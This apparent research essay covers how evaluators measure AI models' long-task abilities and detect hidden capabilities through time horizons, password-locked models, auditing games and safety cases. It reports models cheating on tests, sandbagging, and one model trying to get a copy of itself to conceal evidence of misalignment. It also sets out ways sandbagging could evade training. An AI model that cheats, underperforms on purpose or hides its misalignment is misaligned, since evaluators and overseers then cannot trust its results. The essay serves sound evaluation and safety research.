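The intervals widen for the longest time horizons because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

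The choice of tasks matters too. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent from the 2 hours 18 minutes measured on the previous task set. The human times are another source of error, since METR discards failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis.

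Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

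METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with another update in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. In one task they had to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

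### Four scaffolds and two models

METR usually tests models in one of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe chooses each action using several subagents, which are separate calls to a model. One suggests a strategy, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Many programmers use commercial scaffolds instead. Anthropic optimises Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. Both scaffolds include elaborate prompts with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Codex is otherwise a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better file editor. Claude Code can also start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. METR may underestimate models by not using these products.

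In February 2026 METR tested this suspicion. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then recalculated the time horizons on many randomly redrawn samples of the results (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

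METR also looked for faults that might have held the commercial scaffolds back. It read transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse, and rescored correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget of 8 million tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed its time horizon.

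Some of the failures seem to come from using these products for work they weren't designed for. Programmers usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, but nobody does so during METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 once wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of starting again. The METR researcher who ran the comparison wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its list. If so, a scaffold that encourages planning can make a model worse at revising its plan.

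### What a null result between scaffolds leaves open

The comparison is good evidence that METR wasn't missing a large gain from two popular products, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. An improvement of 30 percent could easily go unnoticed, because METR's intervals have typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction and comparisons on the same tasks are only somewhat more precise. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit the Codex scaffold better. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller effect could still be quite large.

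The result is even weaker evidence about scaffolds that nobody has built. All four scaffolds in METR's comparison are general-purpose and leave the model to work out how to divide up the task. The large gains in earlier experiments came from software that did some of the dividing, for example by giving the model one subgoal at a time. A criminal group could build a scaffold for breaking into one particular kind of network, and METR's comparison provides almost no evidence about how much that would help a model.

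New models may also need different scaffolds from old ones. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. A small amount of work on the scaffold substantially raised the performance of OpenAI's o1 models, and METR couldn't confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. In January 2026, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks after METR switched to new testing software. METR took this as a sign that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

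The comparison suggests that a different general-purpose scaffold probably wouldn't change the result much for models like these. An inability argument requires the stronger claim that no scaffold a determined user might build would change the result much.

### How METR tries to find the missing ability

No evaluator can try every scaffold, so in its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) advises evaluators to study why a model fails and then estimate what moderate further work would fix.

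The evaluator starts with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available. She runs the model on a development set, which is separate from the final test, so that she can improve the prompts and scaffold without tailoring them to the scored tasks. She then reads the failed attempts, finds the most important causes of failure and sorts them as follows. The examples adapt METR's categories to the billing migration.

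| METR's category | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix for almost any task | The scaffold cuts off half the instructions | Fixes it, even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may hurt elsewhere | The model's notes are too short to be useful, but longer ones fill its context | Improves it on the development set, or decides in advance to treat it as spurious |
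| Real: no obvious fix | The model forgets that four modules depend on a table | Tries to fix it on the development set, but lets later failures stand |

She repeats this until she has fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new causes keep appearing, she may stop after dealing with the five most important ones. She runs the final test only after she has stopped.

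Counting some failures as successes can spare evaluators some fine-tuning. For example, if a model refuses a task on ethical grounds, a little fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal, so the evaluator can credit the model with the ability to do the task.

METR also lists warning signs. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and much higher scores on the development set than on the final test suggest that evaluators have overfitted their methods. Evaluators should try the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, and perhaps on a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a given string. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

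METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", since it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the categories behave as expected. METR also acknowledges in its guide to autonomy evaluations that the procedure may give too low an estimate if a fixable weakness never appears as a specific failure. Mistaking a real failure for a spurious one would make the estimate too high.

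The "real" category is the weak point when classifying failures on long tasks. METR's examples include forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the context, which are the problems one would expect from a model that had practised only short tasks. But in earlier experiments, a different display or a curriculum reduced problems of this kind. A failure with no obvious fix may still have a fix that takes a week to find, so whether it is labelled "real" depends on what the evaluator tried as well as what the model lacks.

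METR's later description of its time-horizon tests follows the same outline: a small development set, a choice of scaffold, fixes for spurious failures, and then the larger test. It doesn't mention fine-tuning. The figures are therefore evidence of what prompts and scaffolds can bring out of a model, but they provide very little evidence of what brief training would add.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

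Scoring can matter far more than the choice between scaffolds. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

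METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 percent time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours from the same attempts, at least 23 times as long. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

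Cheating had been a much smaller problem seven months earlier, when METR confirmed it in 14 of 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those attempts as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Sol cheated more often, and its horizon was near the top of METR's range, where a few tasks can shift the whole curve.

An evaluator measuring latent ability does best to treat a cheating attempt as missing data, because the model didn't do the task but might have done it without the shortcut. Counting the attempt as a failure can hide an ability, and counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator could close the loophole, clarify the rules and run the task again.

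METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. The inference is reasonable, but it's no longer based mainly on the time horizon.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to low risk

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how such an argument works when the measurement is more reliable. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could pose either of two dangers within six months. They might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or they might become able to acquire resources, run independently of people and avoid being shut down.

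The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. To see how much higher the estimate could go, METR removed seven faulty tasks, which raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and then also counted cheating as success, which raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Giving the model more than 5 million tokens per attempt made only a modest difference. With the Codex scaffold, the model's horizon was less than an hour, much lower than with METR's own scaffold, although the set of tasks was slightly different.

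METR then projected growth over the next six months. It allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models 60 days earlier, used a growth rate near the top of the plausible range, and arrived at a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other methods might give a longer horizon, it adopted 20 hours as its upper bound. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval reaching 66 hours. The "worst case" therefore no longer looks very extreme, although this result doesn't test the projection directly because it comes from another company's model on a newer set of tasks.

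METR also relied on statements from OpenAI to get from a measured horizon to an upper bound. OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation method or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its written reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. None of the assurances METR lists concerns the length of the training tasks, so they don't help explain why the model failed its longest tests. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, though three of the attempts at each used an earlier version of the model.

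METR had less direct evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wasn't sandbagging, and described that evidence as weak. It thought the model could easily recognise METR's tests, so the model could have known when to hold back. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven of them, and a human review dismissed all seven as false alarms. The monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss about a fifth of real cases even if they resembled the artificial ones. Only 31 of the transcripts came from METR's tests of AI research ability, and the rest came from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour.

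METR put more weight on how well the result fitted other evidence. The time horizon was on trend, other benchmarks showed a similar mild improvement over GPT-5, and OpenAI had expected about as much. A model that was holding back would have had to underperform by a plausible amount on many tests at once. This is evidence against sandbagging by one unusual model, but it can't reveal an error that affects every model in the same way. If METR's methods had also missed part of earlier models' long-horizon ability, the trend would be too low and the new result would still fit it.

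METR added that the model was too unreliable to carry out sophisticated sabotage. This argument would be circular on its own, since a sandbagging model would also look unreliable, but METR said it based the claim largely on experience with previous models. That experience was less reassuring by the time METR tested Sol. Incidents at OpenAI included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took some comfort from having detected such behaviour, but said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

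The final step was to compare the 20-hour bound with what the two dangers would require. METR argued that benchmarks exaggerate how well models do in messier settings. Models that could solve hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found little or no benefit from AI. Later evidence partly supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

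However, the study of programmers now provides weaker support. METR says in *Progress Report December* (2026) that newer models do speed programmers up, and that the study's method has become unreliable, partly because some programmers no longer want to take part and some leave out tasks on which they expect AI to help.

METR has since tried to measure AI's effect on AI research more directly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

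## Models built to hide an ability: what fine-tuning recovers

METR's guidelines suggest testing an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, and several groups have run such tests since 2024. They mostly used fine-tuning, and a handful of good examples usually recovered the hidden ability. But none of these tests involved hiding the ability to plan a long task.

Locked models are useful because researchers know how much ability is hidden. If an evaluator raises a commercial model's score from 40 to 60 percent, she can't tell whether 60 is the best it can do. With a locked model, she can compare the result with the score the model gets when the password is in the prompt. Suppose it scores 30 percent without the password and 80 percent with it. An elicitation method that reaches 75 percent without the password has recovered 45 of the 50 hidden points, or 90 percent.

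Trying to recover an ability from a model built to hide it tests the recovery method. Failure shows that the method can miss an ability the model has, but even a method that succeeds may fail on another kind of task, or on a model that underperforms for another reason.

### What a few demonstrations recover

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers without the password.

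On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because an answer like "C" contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the code-fault task, scores stayed well below those achieved with the password, apparently because the model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

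Training on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as one group of MMLU subjects, usually raised scores in the other areas too, even when each area had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. A locked model trained on a weaker model's demonstrations outperformed the weaker model, but often stayed far below its own hidden level of ability, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The billing migration would have a similar problem, because an evaluator may have few good records of week-long projects to train on.

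Evaluators who lack good demonstrations can still train a model by reward if they can recognise a correct answer. In one version, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code and code faults, but only if the locked model already gave a right answer occasionally. In maths it almost never did, and the training worked much less well. The long chains in *h1* caused the same difficulty even though no ability had been hidden, so evaluators can't tell from a flat score after reward-based training whether an ability is hidden or missing. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped. Researchers also reported in 2026 that models can resist reward-based elicitation if trained to do so, but that fine-tuning on example traces recovered the ability.

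Some of these locks were probably fairly weak, since training on poor answers, much like those the locked models already gave, slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. In a separate experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their models had practised the hidden skills thoroughly, which may have made good answers unusually easy to bring out. They therefore think their results are weaker evidence about abilities that a test misses by accident than about deliberate sandbagging.

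*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a more robust password lock called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is absent. It compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities but steering failed, though only fine-tuning worked for code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

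### One team against ten models

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding an ability. Someone evaluating a commercial model doesn't know whether it is hiding one, and also has to avoid mistaking a weak model for one that is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem through a contest between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI. One team prepared ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final, and the other had to identify which were underperforming.

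The practice models were fairly easy to judge. The detecting team caught one of the two that were underperforming, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. In the final, "Cedar" underperformed on many kinds of task, and "Oak" only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses command-line and programming tools to find a hidden string. The other three models were honest, though two had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

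The team first had 160 person-hours, during which it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, was more than 90 percent confident that each honest model was underperforming, and recommended only Cedar for deployment. It then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models, and by the end had classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried further methods after the game, when they already knew the correct classifications.

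| Method | Underperforming models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some clues in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Prompting | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak | Similar gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Probes for deception | Clear signal for Cedar, none for Oak | False alarms, some caused by double negatives |
| Training on one demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery in both | Sometimes gains of 10 points or more |
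| Training on a different task | Large gains for Cedar, none on Oak's hidden skill | Some gains |
| Training not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Small, unreliable gains | Not a reliable way to tell them apart |

One honest model, "Yew", was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look much larger. The team became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. It was just a weak model, and the team had expected more because of its apparent size. An evaluator who expects a large commercial model to be able to plan could make the same mistake when the model fails a long project.

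Training on a single demonstration worked best, but the team ran out of time to try it on capture-the-flag. In the first round, the team had correctly suspected Oak of hiding an ability. In the second, it trained Oak on demonstrations of other tasks and wrongly cleared it when Oak's capture-the-flag performance didn't improve. The test relied on training on some tasks to unlock abilities on others, which worked for Greenblatt and colleagues but doesn't always work.

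Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one successful capture-the-flag attempt, which raised its score by about 35 points, compared with only 13 points from the password. Either the model learned something from the demonstration or the password didn't bring out everything it could do, so the score with the password isn't always the model's best.

Removing underperformance was therefore easier than detecting it. When a score jumps after training, an evaluator often can't tell whether the model was hiding its ability or the first test drew it out poorly. But she may not need to know, since either way the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested task.

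They also caution that ten models and one detecting team can't provide reliable success rates, and that the two underperforming models in the final both came from Llama-3.3-70B. More importantly, locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own reasoning. A locked model follows a fixed rule that researchers trained into it. A model that reasons about why it should hold back might adapt to the elicitation, for example by doing well on anything that looks like training and continuing to underperform elsewhere. If the model writes down that reasoning, however, it could be easier to catch.

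### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) also tried to recover hidden abilities, but without demonstrations, by adding small random numbers to a model's weights. This should make an honest model worse, but in an underperforming model it might disrupt whatever holds the score down before it damages the ability. They tried about 100 noise strengths with five random draws each and divided the best score by the score without noise.

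This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models, and between about 1.2 and 10.3 for locked models and models told to underperform. But a high ratio doesn't mean that the ability came back. The model with the ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10 percent, and guessing on four-option questions gives about 25 percent. Noise that only turned its deliberately wrong answers into random guesses would have more than doubled its score.

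One of their experiments is closer to real sandbagging than a password lock. They asked Mistral Large to perform as well as possible on maths problems, but a developer's note in its files said it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. The model underperformed without being told to, and noise raised its score by about half. When the note said poor results would prevent deployment, noise raised the score by less than a tenth. These are single measurements on a subset of the problems, but they suggest that this kind of underperformance is fairly easy to disrupt.

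Since then, noise has worked poorly on models with trained locks. Le and colleagues found that it recovered at most 3 percent of the gap on eleven locked models. In Taylor and colleagues' models, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the model underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where it did not. The method would also be impractical for a project that takes a week, because the original procedure runs the whole test about 500 times.

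### Editing internal activity

In August 2026, Le and colleagues challenged the finding that steering fails. Steering usually adds a fixed pattern to the numbers a model computes internally. They instead used the average difference between those numbers in honest and underperforming runs as a direction. At five layers, they then set the model's position along that direction to its honest value.

In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the honest state was at +68. Accuracy barely changed until the edit had moved the model roughly 60 percent of the way from the locked state to the honest one, and then it rose sharply. A common alternative sets the value to zero, which is only about 30 percent of the way and may explain why earlier attempts at steering failed.

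On multiple-choice questions, the edit recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap in all eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent. On code, the edit recovered 92 percent or more in three models specialised for programming but 39 percent in a general-purpose one, and it damaged that model's ability to write working code.

The method has a serious weakness for evaluators, though, because it needs at least a few examples of the model behaving honestly, and in the main experiments the researchers used the password to get them. The examples can come from an easier subject, since a direction found with school science questions also restored the model's ability to answer hazardous biology questions, but they must involve the same kind of underperformance. When Le and colleagues didn't use a password, they recovered only about 28 percent of the gap.

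The edit also failed on their own circuit-broken model, where accuracy fell slightly, and fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the gap. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning seemed to recover 89 percent when they looked only at the letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and actual recovery was only 35 percent. A test that checks only the chosen letter can therefore badly overstate how much of an ability has been recovered.

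Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. They counted two heads as linked if their outputs varied together across questions. In all four models, heads had fewer links to others in their group when they told the model to underperform. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, or used four demonstrations to train small adjustments to those heads alone.

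For models told to underperform, the trained adjustments did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Mistral-24B scored 71 percent on MMLU with the adjustments and 68 percent with full fine-tuning, and the results with the adjustments varied less from run to run. The advantage was much larger on two password-locked Mistral models. Both scored about 52 percent with the adjustments, but only 28 and 18 percent with full fine-tuning. A handful of demonstrations was probably too few for fine-tuning, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

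However, these two locked models scored 58 and 51 percent with no training when the prompt included five solved examples. So a failure after fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't mean the ability is missing, and an evaluator should also try simple methods such as prompting. Niyigaba and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear whether their method would help with anything longer.

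### Whether any test hides a long skill

In most of these tests, the hidden skill can be shown in a single response. The maths problems take several steps, and the very small models in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment apply simple functions one after another, but neither task requires the model to act, look at the result and revise a plan.

Oak's capture-the-flag challenges are the closest to a long task, because each command depends on what earlier ones revealed. But each challenge is a small puzzle, not a project lasting days. Oak also often underperformed by botching its tool calls, so it may have been hiding mainly its ability to carry out steps rather than its ability to choose them.

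Success on short tasks might not carry over to long ones, partly because small shortfalls compound. Suppose a locked model gets 50 percent of single steps right without its password and 99.5 percent with it. If fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy without the password to 98 percent, it recovers 97 percent of the gap. But if errors are independent and never corrected, the fine-tuned model completes a hundred-step task only about 13 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent with the password. An elicitation method that looks almost perfect on short tasks could therefore miss most of a model's ability on long ones.

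Good demonstrations of long tasks are also scarce, and they may reveal the plan. One test in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models, including honest ones, scored close to 100 percent because they could repeat the moves. A record of a successful billing migration could likewise show the model which tables to move first in a similar migration. To measure planning, the evaluator would need to test the model on a project that required a different order of steps.

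An evaluator who has only short demonstrations has to hope that training on them also unlocks longer work. It might not. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its performance on the tasks where it was holding back, and training on ten-minute tasks might similarly fail to help a model that holds back only on week-long projects. Training with rewards instead would be hard if the model never finishes a long project.

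Long-horizon planning might also be harder to bring out than the skills in these tests, even in a model that isn't hiding it. Greenblatt and colleagues' models had recently practised the same skills they then hid. A model trained only on short episodes may never have combined the skills that a billing migration needs. A single demonstration could bring back a skill the model has practised, but it's much less likely to be enough for a task the model has never done as a whole.

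Researchers could test this with two copies of Nie and colleagues' small model, one that had learned sixteen-step workflows and one that had learned only four-step ones. They could lock the sixteen-step ability in the first copy and fine-tune both copies on the same short examples. If only the locked copy improved on long workflows, the examples would have brought out an ability it already had. If both improved equally, the examples could have taught it. If neither improved, fine-tuning on short examples would have failed to recover a long-horizon ability that the researchers knew the locked copy had.

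## What an inability argument in a safety case must prove

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model can't run a week-long break-in to a hospital's computer network. It has given the model long projects, fine-tuned it, and watched it fail. To make an inability argument as *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it, the developer must also show that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if every restriction were removed and the weights were published. A claim that depends on monitoring or limited access is a control argument instead.

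Their inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has found the strategies that the model or its users could follow to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has for these tasks.
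5. The model will remain unable to do them throughout its deployment, even if it learns from its work or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model will be.

An evaluator can directly observe only the failure. The other five premises connect that failure to the harm, and all of them are harder to defend for long-horizon planning than for a skill that a model can show in one answer.

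Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give an example of an inability argument for cyberattacks. Their template starts with the least demanding harmful uses, such as a person with no technical training using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with these, they reason, it is unlikely to be dangerous in other uses. The template also calls for separate evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model wasn't sandbagging, since either problem could make scores misleadingly low.

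Balesni and colleagues (2024) made a similar proposal for agents that covertly pursue their own goals. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes that proposal as assuming that the model is misaligned and not relying on its good intentions. On this assumption, a model's failure on a test is weak evidence of inability until the developer has shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

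### Whether the harm needs a long plan

A model's inability to plan far ahead protects people only if every route to the harm needs a long plan. Analysts who start with the easiest harmful uses, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, tend to find short routes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team under Stephen Barrett, describes three hypothetical ways in which an employee's mistake could let a company's own model cause severe harm. Only the first requires long-horizon planning. In that scenario, a researcher tests an agent in an environment with too many permissions, and the agent collects passwords, sends them outside the company and establishes itself there. In the second, a coding assistant changes a setting that later brings down cloud services, which requires only coding ability. In the third, a security tool writes a patch with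 a weakness that outsiders exploit, which requires both coding ability and cybersecurity skill. An inability argument based on planning would not address the second and third scenarios.

A person can also supply the plan. If a criminal knows how to break into a hospital network and needs help only with the individual steps, a model with a ten-minute horizon may be enough. Goemans and colleagues therefore include experiments in which people work on the proxy tasks with the model's help. These experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker would.

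It's also hard to choose a proxy task that the harm requires. The billing migration is a poor proxy for the hospital break-in, because a model could fail it because it doesn't know databases and still know how to move through a network. A better proxy is part of the break-in, such as keeping an accurate record over 200 steps of which machines the model has entered. But a simple program could keep that record for the model. So for each proxy task, the developer has to show that the harm requires it and that no scaffold or user could easily do it instead. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks their model does badly on.

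The red team will miss some strategies, and the model might think of one of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could use tests of the model's planning ability to argue that this is unlikely. An evaluator who underestimates that ability would then be wrong about both what the model can carry out and what it can think up, which would undermine two premises of the argument.

### Why fine-tuning may not settle it

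Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for this purpose. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good behaviour once the model has tried it. They also list ways demonstrations can fail to bring out an ability. The model might be able to do the task by a method other than the one demonstrated, the training might go wrong for technical reasons, the examples might be too few or too similar, or an advanced model might resist. They say the assumptions behind fine-tuning on demonstrations are not well understood.

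Long tasks make most of these problems worse. There are more ways to complete a week-long project than to answer a question, and each example takes an expert a week to produce. In the route-finding experiments, direct training failed at a depth that the same models could handle after shorter training. The stress tests on locked models are more encouraging, but the skills hidden in those models were mostly for short tasks.

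Redwood Research breaks the problem down further, starting with what the developer wants to bound. This may be the most that people could get out of the model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it, or the most that the model itself might do in real-world use, where something in its input could trigger behaviour that the tests never showed.

The developer bounds what people could do mainly by comparing their labour and skill with those of its red team. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors that stands in for terrorists acting alone. The red team is probably larger and more skilled, and it can read the same published research. If methods improve later, the developer can repeat the tests as long as it still controls the weights. If it has published the weights, it would have to outdo the whole research community for years. Calendar time also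 matters for long tasks. A red team with three weeks before a release can hire more people, but if each trial of a scaffold takes a week, it can try only a few rounds of changes.

Bounding what the model might do is harder, because a more skilful red team doesn't help much if the model is hiding something. The developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely or that fine-tuning would have removed it. The fine-tuning argument requires three things. A model that would sandbag on the test must also sandbag on the training tasks, doing so must lower its reward or raise its loss, and the training must then remove the sandbagging.

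Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by smaller models, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses may look normal. Holding back on only a few tasks should make that pattern look unusual, while a model that holds back on many has to withstand engineers' efforts to improve it. This reasoning fits long-horizon planning poorly because every model does worse as tasks get longer, so a model that held back only on the longest ones would have an ordinary profile. However, developers want to sell agents that can work for days, so they would train against a general reluctance to finish long projects.

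An inability argument must show that training would correct a model that deliberately underperforms. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If collusion with other models is among the test tasks, training will never correct a model that hides only its ability to collude. Similarly, training on ten-minute tasks will never correct a model that holds back only on week-long ones.

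Even training on full-length tasks may fail to elicit a model's planning ability, because people write the demonstrations. A model that can recognise its own writing could imitate them faithfully in training but underperform when the earlier steps are its own. By the third day of a project, almost everything in its context is its own work, so it would have plenty of evidence of who wrote those steps. Redwood Research's remedy is to splice human passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whether it or a person will write the next word.

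An inability argument must show that training penalises a model for performing below its real ability. Training on weak demonstrations can leave a model well below that ability, as with the locked models. Models also work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that copied a human might do worse than one left alone. People can partly make up for this by spending extra time, such as a week constructing an action that takes an agent five minutes, but they lose that advantage when the agent's task takes a week.

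Not sandbagging is a simple lesson, and Redwood Research expects that a model would usually learn it from few training examples. The exception is sandbagging so rare that it hardly affects the training loss. This is easy in a long project, where one deliberate mistake in a thousand steps changes the average loss very little but can ruin the project.

### Learning that nobody can train directly

All of this assumes that training could in principle produce the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Redwood Research describes a case in which it might not, and this possibility poses the greatest problem for an inability argument about long tasks.

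A model with a recurrent state updates a set of internal numbers as it works and carries them forward. Such a model might be trained to learn over a few days, for example by exploring an unfamiliar program on Monday and fixing faults in it faster on Wednesday. The skills this requires, such as identifying what went wrong and storing it in a usable form, may work just as well over a month. If so, the model could learn over a month without having trained for that long, through the kind of transfer that Christiano thought plausible.

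The developer may be unable to teach month-long learning directly. The training algorithm would have to trace an error on day 30 back through every change in the model's state since day one and work out which changes caused it. The standard method, backpropagation through time, is known for failing to converge on long sequences. So the model might gain this ability from training on short tasks even if training on long ones can't produce it.

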